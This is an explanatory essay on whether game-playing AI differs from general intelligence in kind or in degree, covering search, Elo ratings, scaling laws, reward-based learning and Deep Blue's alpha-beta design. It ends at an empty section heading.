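# Whether the gap between game-playing AI and general intelligence is one of kind or of degree

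## What narrow, general, qualitative and quantitative mean here

*AlphaGo*, Google's post about its Go-playing program, dates the first game a computer mastered, noughts and crosses, to 1952. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today no human can match the best chess programs. But Deep Blue could not have played draughts, which has simpler rules and fits on the same board, unless its programmers had written new software.

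Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what separates a game-playing program from a person who can pick up draughts in an afternoon. Some think the gap is quantitative, a matter of degree, and that more computing power, larger models and more varied training will close it. Others think it is qualitative, a matter of kind, and that closing it requires a method nobody has yet found. Both views are hard to test as they stand, because "general", "qualitative" and "method" each have more than one meaning.

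A narrow system is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, it was built or trained for. General intelligence is the ability to become competent at a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives Deep Blue as a prime example of narrowness. It adds that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not submit a valid move, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

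The word "become" matters in that definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by whether a system must do tasks from the start or be able to learn them. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) proposes judging models by their performance over many tasks, because averaging accuracy over n independent tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n compared with a single task. But a system can get a good average by training on every task in the list. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

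### A game as a decision problem

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a game as a sequence of decisions. The positions are states and the legal moves are actions. The rules fix which state follows each action, and a reward arrives at the end, commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Here is a state from noughts and crosses, with X to move:

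```
X | O | O
. | X | .
. | X | O
```

Three squares are empty. If X takes the middle-left or bottom-left square, O completes the right-hand column and X scores −1. If X takes the middle-right square, O can either take the bottom-left square, which lets X complete the middle row and score +1, or take the middle-left square, which leads to a draw and a score of 0. O will choose the draw, so the middle-right square is worth 0 to X. This is X's best move, because the other two are worth −1.

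This is called search, which means choosing a move by working through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. The version above, in which each player in turn picks the outcome that is best for them, is called minimax. Noughts and crosses has at most 3^9 = 19,683 board arrangements, so a computer can follow every line to its end. Chess has far too many for that, so a chess program stops searching at some depth and uses a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. A sound policy for the position above returns "middle right", and may do so without searching.

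Programmers can write a policy or a value function by hand, or a program can learn one. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. A simple program for noughts and crosses might keep a table with one number per position, raising the numbers for positions that came before wins and lowering those for positions that came before losses. A table for chess would be far too large, so a learning program uses a neural network instead, a function with many adjustable numbers that must give sensible values for positions that did not appear in training. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the same system. It provides unlimited games against an opponent of about the right strength.

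All of this starts after somebody has specified the states, the actions and the reward. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *General intelligence* illustrates this limit with AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. A prank telephone call the night before might have tired Lee and improved AlphaGo's chances, but AlphaGo could plan only over legal Go moves and could not learn about telephones or sleep.

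A language model is a neural network that starts from different material, a very large body of mostly human-made data. Its developers first train it to predict text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. The first and broadest phase is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word of each passage serves as the correct answer. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which Goldfeder and colleagues credit with the rise of GPTs, the family of language models that OpenAI made famous.

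### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players and chess programs share a yardstick, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It turns a rating lead of D points into a prediction:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. Equal players (D = 0) each have an expected score of ½. For D = 400, the power of ten is 10^(−1) = 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. Plaat puts a beginner at around 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. At each of these 800-point gaps, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.99.

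Elo ratings come entirely from results between players of the same game, so they measure skill at that game alone. A program can gain a thousand points at chess and still have no rating at draughts, because it cannot play draughts. General intelligence is about how many such skills a system could acquire, which an Elo rating does not measure.

### Whether humans are general at all

One objection to using people as the model of generality is that people are not general either. In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued the objection at length in February 2026.

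They argue that evolution adapted humans to the tasks they needed to survive, and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, shows the most that human adaptation has achieved in chess, but it is now not especially difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

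They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learner does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and exactly one in nineteen of them returns 0 for 0. The data alone don't favour any answer, so anyone who guesses well is assuming something about which functions are likely. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks.

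The mathematics is sound, but the average runs over all possible functions, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the theorem to natural selection: if the first creatures carried functions drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. They note that living things and machines nonetheless often learn well. The theorem rules out a learner that is good at everything, but because it applies to brains and computers alike, it cannot show a difference of kind between them.

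Hassabis draws the same line between the general and the universal in his answer to LeCun. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but claims that the brain is an approximate Turing machine (the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. An ordinary desktop computer is also an approximate Turing machine, even if it runs only a chess program, so universality in Turing's sense can hardly be what a narrow system lacks.

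His other reply is stronger. Carlsen may not play perfectly, but humans invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Generality in this sense is relative. GreaterWrong's entry defines it as having much more widely applicable intelligence than a chimpanzee, which is compatible with being hopeless at some things. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Johnson, who wrote about their essay for the University of California, they hold that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universal mastery, since no individual human has either. They also conclude that current language models already qualify, which is much more contentious, and one can accept the standard without accepting that conclusion.

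Little of the dispute remains if "general" means "broader than". Goldfeder and colleagues credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range that evolution prepared them for, and propose to measure machines by how fast they learn new tasks. They object to the word "general" and to treating human performance as the target. Carlsen's losses to computers show the limits of human skill at one game and have no bearing on how many games people can learn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticize using humans as the yardstick, but they still call chess machines narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

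### What "qualitative" can mean

Someone who calls the gap qualitative may be making any of three claims, and a result that supports one can count against another.

The boldest claim is that the present method has a ceiling and cannot close the gap at any scale. Fortune (2026) reported a claim of this kind from Hassabis and LeCun, who both told audiences at Davos that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. It also quotes Hassabis as saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, which is a weaker claim because more of the same might close even a large gap. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further and claims that AGI is impossible for any machine. The essay attacks the argument that brains are physical, that computers can compute whatever physical systems do, and that a computer could therefore do anything a brain does.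 Even if that argument succeeds, it shows only that a suitable program exists, not whether any current training method would find it. So a person can reject the impossibility thesis and still believe that the present method has a ceiling.

A different claim is that ability jumps once some quantity passes a threshold. The usual example is brain size. GreaterWrong's entry notes that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans learn an enormous variety of things that chimpanzees do not. If size explains the difference, a modest change in quantity produced what looks like a new kind of mind. But the entry also allows for new cognitive algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Smooth improvement at each step of a task can also produce a jump in results. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish twenty steps without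 error about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%.

The threshold claim is compatible with the view that scale is enough. But until the threshold is reached, results would be disappointing in much the same way as if there were a ceiling, which is one reason a flat stretch of progress is weak evidence for either.

Finally, "qualitative" can mean that a chess program and a human being don't lie on a single scale, so the question of how close the program is to the human has no definite answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a view of this kind. Even on this view, we can still ask whether a given method would master a specified set of tasks.

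### Quantitative relative to what?

A method, or paradigm, is a way of building systems, defined by what the systems learn from and how they learn. Adding compute, data or tasks does not change the method. A gap is quantitative, or one of degree, relative to a method if adding more compute, data and tasks to that method would close it. The same gap can therefore be one of degree relative to one method and one of kind relative to another.

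Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess using minimax with a value function, a design that Alan Turing proposed in 1952. At Go, by Plaat's account, minimax did much worse than Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that samples continuations at random where minimax tries every move. The new search made Go programs much stronger, but they then stayed around strong amateur level for years, until AlphaGo combined the same kind of search with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. The gap between chess and Go was not qualitative in principle, because a computer of unlimited speed could play perfect Go by minimax, as in noughts and crosses, but in practice nobody could build one. "At any scale" therefore has to mean any scale that somebody could reach, because otherwise the ceiling claim is false of even the crudest search program.

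The number of new paradigms in this history depends on how broadly "paradigm" is defined. Plaat, whose preface dates from 2020, sees several within game-playing alone, as research moved from heuristic planning (search with hand-written rules of thumb) to adaptive sampling, to deep learning and to self-play. By that count, new paradigms arrive every few years, and a prediction that general intelligence needs another one is nearly safe. A broader definition might treat everything since the first deep-learning game players as one paradigm, neural networks trained with ever more compute, which makes it easy to predict that no new one is needed. Two people could therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about whether general intelligence needs a new paradigm.

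Text pretraining is hard to classify because it looks like a new method if we consider what the system learns from, but the difference is less clear if we consider how it learns. A self-play program generates its own experience and learns from wins and losses, while a language model in pretraining learns from what people have written, without an opponent or a game to win. In both cases, though, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce an error or raise a score. One can even describe writing as a game in Plaat's terms, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action, and developers often apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining.

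Whether pretraining counts as a new method affects what the history of AI is evidence for. If it was new, then progress from Deep Blue to current language models already included the kind of break that the qualitative view expects, though whether another is needed remains an open question. If pretraining was the old method with more varied data, then the breadth of language models is the best evidence so far that a difference of degree can look like a difference of kind.

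## The argument that more scale is enough

People who think the gap is one of degree rarely spell out their case from start to finish, but four claims recur in what they write:

1. General methods that exploit computing power ("compute") eventually beat systems that rely on hand-written human knowledge. Deep Blue tests this claim, as do AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, and its successor MuZero.
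2. Performance rises predictably with compute, data and model size. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and code tests whether the rise extends to hard reasoning.
3. Training on enough varied tasks produces general skill and not just a pile of separate skills. Agents that train on many games test this, and so do language models that play chess.
4. No known barrier stops the process before it reaches general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games that no player has seen before, is a search for one.

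If all four hold, developers can reach general intelligence by adding compute, data and tasks to the methods they already have. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this prospect "prosaic AGI" in 2016. Such a system would replicate human behaviour without anyone having learned anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Christiano claimed only that the chance of this was above 10%. His reasons were that he knew of no convincing argument against it and that learning algorithms with plenty of compute had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

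Issawiki's *Prosaic AI* gives two reasons why more scale might be enough. There may be nothing deep about intelligence, in which case bigger versions of existing systems could come to do everything people do. Or intelligence may have a simple core, an algorithm that a large enough training run would find. *Foom & Doom 1* also argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", with the human brain as proof that it exists, but expects it to arrive as a new paradigm. So people who believe in a simple core can still disagree over whether today's training would find it, and therefore over whether the gap is one of degree or of kind.

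### What compute has beaten so far

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, is the classic statement of the case for compute. Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in more of what people know about the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile compute keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more of it does better. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of compute.

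He gives four examples. In chess, a program using massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced all of these with neural networks that have very little built in.

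This is good evidence about how to build a system for a given task. But each of the four contests involved a single task, and the winning systems were about as narrow as the losing ones. Sutton calls a method "general" if researchers can apply it to many problems, even if each resulting system solves only one. Search worked in both chess and Go, for example, but a program that searched chess positions gained no ability at Go.

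"The Bitter Lesson" also does not say that existing methods are enough. Go programs needed learned value functions as well as faster computers, and the essay ends by calling for "meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity for themselves, without saying whether anyone has them yet. A researcher could accept the whole essay and still look for new methods.

### What a scaling law predicts

The claim that performance rises predictably rests on scaling laws, the curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For language models the usual measure is the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, works with a curve from OpenAI's research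 on GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. Since 3,640^(−0.048) is about 0.675, the predicted loss is 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 18% would have the same loss. With 1,000 times the compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.24, which corresponds to a probability of about 29%.

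The exponent is small, so the gains are slow. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times the compute. The curve can't continue for ever, because it heads towards zero and no human text is perfectly predictable. Still, such curves have held over a very wide range. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in his essay *Will scaling work?* (2023) that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute.

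A forecast of the loss does not predict which abilities a model will have, though. The loss is an average over all the text, and the passages that require a particular ability may be a tiny share of it, so the loss can follow its curve exactly whether or not that ability has appeared. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake. But the total loss is between one and two bits per character by the time a model's output sounds human, and a model that always got such pronouns right would beat one that guessed them at random by less than 0.02 bits. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds far less still to the loss.

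GPT-3's loss, for example, matched the value predicted from the curve. But people were surprised that it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt and without further training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that this ability would appear at that point, and said "I don't know" about what the next drop in loss would bring.

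In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that appear in large models but not small ones, and that can't be predicted from the small models' curves. *The scaling hypothesis*, a set of online notes with the same title as Gwern's essay, records that Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the finding. Some jumps do come from how the task is scored, as in the earlier example of twenty steps without an error. But predicting such a jump requires knowing the model's accuracy at each step of that task, which the overall loss does not show.

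### Why varied training might produce general skill

Gwern argues that a model pretrained to predict text can improve only so far by learning simple patterns. Guessing characters at random gives an error of 8 bits per character. A model that has learned letter frequencies has an error of about 5 bits, and one that has learned spelling and punctuation has an error of 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, a model's sentences start to make sense. People average about 0.7. The remaining errors come from passages in which the next word depends on causes, intentions or logic, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. To match human performance, a model would have to learn whatever predicting those passages requires.

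A model might memorize its training examples instead of learning general rules, but proponents of scale reply that memorizing eventually becomes impractical. Adding any two numbers below 1,000 from memory takes a table of a million sums, while column addition takes 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If the training text contains only a few sums, the table is easier to learn, but with enough varied sums the rule becomes easier. Variety therefore matters as well as quantity. Gwern cites experiments with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

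The essay also compares GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Training GPT-3 took only about twice the estimated compute, yet GPT-3 could translate, do some arithmetic and write JavaScript that mostly worked, while AlphaGo Zero could play Go. A factor of two in compute can hardly explain that difference in breadth, and the difference in what the two systems learned from is a much better explanation. This supports the claim about varied training, but it also means that compute alone did not make GPT-3 broad.

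Under what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind as of 2020, researchers must still find the right algorithms one by one and can then scale each of them. Only the strong version makes the gap between an existing method and general intelligence one of degree.

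Gwern at first found the argument for pretraining too much like "a magic trick". A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but reaching that loss might take more text than exists, or a different architecture. Gwern came to accept the argument because performance kept improving anyway. That is a good reason to expect further improvement, but it is not nearly enough to rule out a barrier.

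### Scaling the game method or scaling pretraining

Some of the strongest believers in scale are thinking of richer environments rather than more text. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, pick them up, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves, so perception, motor control, memory and a little social intelligence all serve that goal. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and it became good at openings, tactics and endgames without a separate target for each. By the same argument, an agent in a richer environment should develop richer abilities. In the real world, even a reward of +1 for every round pebble collected might eventually favour an agent that could use vehicles, persuade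 people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

The four authors, who include Sutton, do not expect the same from human data. They argue that learning from a fixed data set is enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. A huge record of squirrels gathering nuts would probably not show anyone how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can try things not in the record and find out where it is wrong. *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on McGill University's website, suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title for the paper. Pretraining does not involve interaction.

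So a person can expect scaled-up reinforcement learning to produce general intelligence but expect little from larger language models, which Sutton and Silver have since criticized. Gwern gave most of the credit to pretraining, using LeCun's comparison of learning from unlabelled data to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. Gwern also wondered whether people would soon be discussing a giant pretrained network at the heart of a MuZero-like agent that practised thousands of tasks, and the answer given in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

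Critics of the reward hypothesis have challenged both its evidence and its reliance on a single reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the supporting examples are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, and that much of the systems' success depends on representations supplied by their designers. That is a fair description of AlphaZero, since people defined its states, actions and reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that intelligent creatures balance conflicting objectives and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, which is true as long as someone can choose the weights.

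The hypothesis concerns the goal and leaves the algorithm open, which is its greater weakness on the question of degree or kind. Silver and colleagues allow that a good agent may use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need. A reader can agree that reward is enough and still think that nobody yet has the right algorithm.

### The first-step fallacy

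The oldest objection to the argument for scale is that progress on a narrow task need not be progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the assumption that it must be the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and later used in the title of *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

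The Dreyfus brothers can point to a pattern in AI of small early successes and large expectations. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. A review of Dreyfus in the New York Review of Books describes the same pattern.

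The joke about the monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon works because everyone knows how tall trees are. Patel has a sceptic say that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon, and we know that method's limit from physics. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the limits of neural networks. Early neural networks and early symbolic programs were also different methods, so the failures of one are not a track record for the other. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves describe them as two schools, one using logic and the other statistics. Critics have also been too confident about barriers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which robots now play.

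The objection holds against Deep Blue, whose improvement at chess brought no improvement at anything else. It is weaker against GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict the next token but which also got better at many other things. If those abilities are what they appear to be, this is the pattern that would be expected if the gap were one of degree.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She lists that belief as the first of four fallacies in AI research. She adds a mechanism, shortcut learning, to Dreyfus's logical point. A network can get the right answers from statistical associations that have little to do with the concept its developers had in mind, and it then fails when the situation changes. Benchmarks can hide this, because a program may beat people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset without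 any general ability to answer questions. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle has always been common sense.

The reply, as with sums, is that shortcuts stop working as the data become more varied. This disagreement can be tested. If shortcuts persist at any scale, models should keep doing much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem than on familiar ones. If shortcuts don't persist, the difference should shrink as models grow. Well-known failures are poor tests, because a developer can fix a published example without fixing the underlying fault. Patel, for instance, mentions lapses of common sense that the psychologist Steven Pinker found in ChatGPT and that GPT-4 fixed a month later.

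Mitchell's own account of AI's history also lends some support to the argument for scale. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on simple examples but failed to scale up to complex ones. Deep networks had existed since the 1970s, and she attributes their success after 2010 to huge data sets from the web, fast parallel chips and innovations in training methods. The earlier failure was therefore largely due to a lack of scale, though the new training methods also contributed to the later success. In mid-2021, she considered it an open question whether more layers and more data would bring understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing". She argues against assuming a continuum, but does not claim to have shown that there isn't one.

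### Whether generality is a threshold

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* claims that a system either is generally intelligent or it isn't, with nothing in between. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the kind of universality that Hassabis claimed for the brain. A system is Turing-complete if it meets a few simple requirements, but not if it falls just short. The essay argues that people are generally intelligent because they can form a useful abstraction of anything, such as thinking of a mass of traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. It considers their remaining limits quantitative, since pen and paper make up for a small working memory.

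According to the essay, language models still lack general intelligence, and more scale won't give it to them. A model told that vulpnftj = −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj = 2, although "vulpnftj" almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. The essay attributes this to a template for arithmetic, learned in training, with blanks for names and values. More abstract templates cover mathematics, philosophy or literary analysis, and the model can combine them in a vast number of ways. But only training creates new templates, so a model in use can adapt only by filling in and combining the ones it already has.

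The comparison with Turing-completeness supports this argument as little as it supported Hassabis's, since a desktop chess computer is universal in the same sense. The essay also stresses how easily a system can be Turing-complete, which suggests, if anything, that a modest system might reach the equivalent threshold for intelligence. It concedes that a newly general system could behave so much like its predecessors that outsiders would struggle to notice the change, and a threshold that is so hard to observe is hard to count as evidence. The claim about templates is better because it predicts failure on any task that no combination of learned templates fits.

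An opposing view holds that a mouse already has general intelligence and is just less capable than a human. A mouse predicts what it will sense next, reacts in real time and learns from wrong predictions, and its brain does not seem to differ greatly in design from a human one. If that is right, the hard part of general intelligence is whatever mice already have, and the rest is scale. The weak scaling hypothesis that Gwern attributed to DeepMind includes a version of this view, in which, after a "rat-level AGI", a human-level one is "just more so". This view does not support the case for scaling language models, which learn from text instead of from sensing and acting.

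A mouse cannot learn draughts and can master far fewer tasks than a person, so "already general" can only mean that its way of learning would support the full human range in a bigger brain. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of its mass. That fits the idea of a difference of degree among primates. Rodents with relatively large brains, however, have far fewer neurons than their brain mass would suggest, so a mouse brain enlarged to human size would not be equivalent to a human one. Neuron counts indicate how much a rodent brain must grow to gain neurons, but not what a rodent brain with enough neurons could do.

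### Patel's debate and the supply of data

Patel wrote his essay in December 2023, nine months after the release of GPT-4, as an argument between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic worries most that high-quality text will run out within a year. By a rough extrapolation, training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations. Efficient training splits additional compute about evenly between a larger model and more data, so 100 times the compute requires about ten times the data. On that basis, the Skeptic estimates that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000, too much for a few clever efficiency gains to make up.

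The Believer answers that models can generate their own training material. If a model solves a hard problem even once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success, and the rate may climb to ten in a hundred and then ninety. The Skeptic replies that this brings out abilities the model already has, and that nobody has shown it adding new ones. Other results at the time also gave grounds for doubt. Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times the compute of GPT-4 but scored about the same on standard tests, and GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

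The Believer had the better of that exchange. The Skeptic's deadline passed without progress stalling, and developers have since released models that score far higher on SWE-bench. In August 2024 the research organization Epoch AI examined whether scaling could continue through 2030, and LessWrong's *Scaling laws* lists its answer as yes. Human text is still finite, but developers have shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which trains models without more human writing.

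It is less clear that the scaling argument survived the shortage of text. If reinforcement learning on top of pretraining is the same method applied to more tasks, then scaling overcame the shortage. If it is a different method, then the shortage forced a change of method within about a year, and the original approach of using bigger models and more text was never fully tested. Patel's 70% estimate covers both readings because it includes algorithmic progress.

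## Deep Blue: chess won by fast search

For decades before Deep Blue, researchers expected a strong chess program to reveal something about thought in general. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, granted that such a program might have no practical use but hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for harder problems such as translating languages, orchestrating a melody and logical deduction. He chose chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because most people believed that playing it well required thinking. A good chess machine, he wrote, would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or to narrow our concept of thinking.

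In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written their own chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought that programs might one day do so, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people and liable to turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

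### Minimax and alpha-beta on three moves

Shannon's paper contained most of the design that eventually won. He began by showing that a program can't play chess perfectly by following every line to its end. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

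Shannon offered a rough value function for the positions where the search stops. It counts a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and four fewer legal moves, the position is worth 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 to White.

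Minimax then works backwards from these estimates, as it did for noughts and crosses. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The table uses his values for the three moves (+1, −7 and −6) and made-up numbers for the other replies.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
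| B | −7 | 0 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | −1 | −6 |

White should play A. Plain minimax evaluates all nine positions to find this move, but a program can skip some of them. Suppose it has already found that A is worth +1. It turns to B, and the first reply scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse after B, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +4, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6 and the program can stop again. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

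This shortcut is called alpha-beta search. Newell and Simon invented it, as did John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno, each independently. The number of positions it skips depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program had started with B, then C, then A, it would have evaluated all nine positions. In the best order, with Black's strongest replies to B and C first, it would have evaluated only five.

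The savings grow with depth. With 35 legal moves a turn, a plain minimax search eight half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn, must evaluate 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. But a program needs to find only one good reply to reject a bad move. If it always tries the best move first, it has to try every move at only about half of the levels, and the count falls to 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's average speed, the full search would take about three hours and the ideal one about a sixtieth of a second. Real programs fall somewhere in between because they can't always identify the best move before searching.

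### The machine that beat Kasparov

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to make a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, about a thousand times faster and see what happened. By 1997, Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, 16 in each of the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run its own alpha-beta search.

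The value function was also in hardware and had been designed by hand. The designers aimed to include every consideration found in chess books, plus extra terms for the known weaknesses of chess computers. Deep Blue also had databases of openings and endgames. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that the designers did not speculate about the future of AI in their paper on the system, though newspapers speculated about it a great deal.

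The result surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that after the 1996 match he told his introductory AI class that computers were many years from challenging the best humans.

### What each doubling of hardware bought

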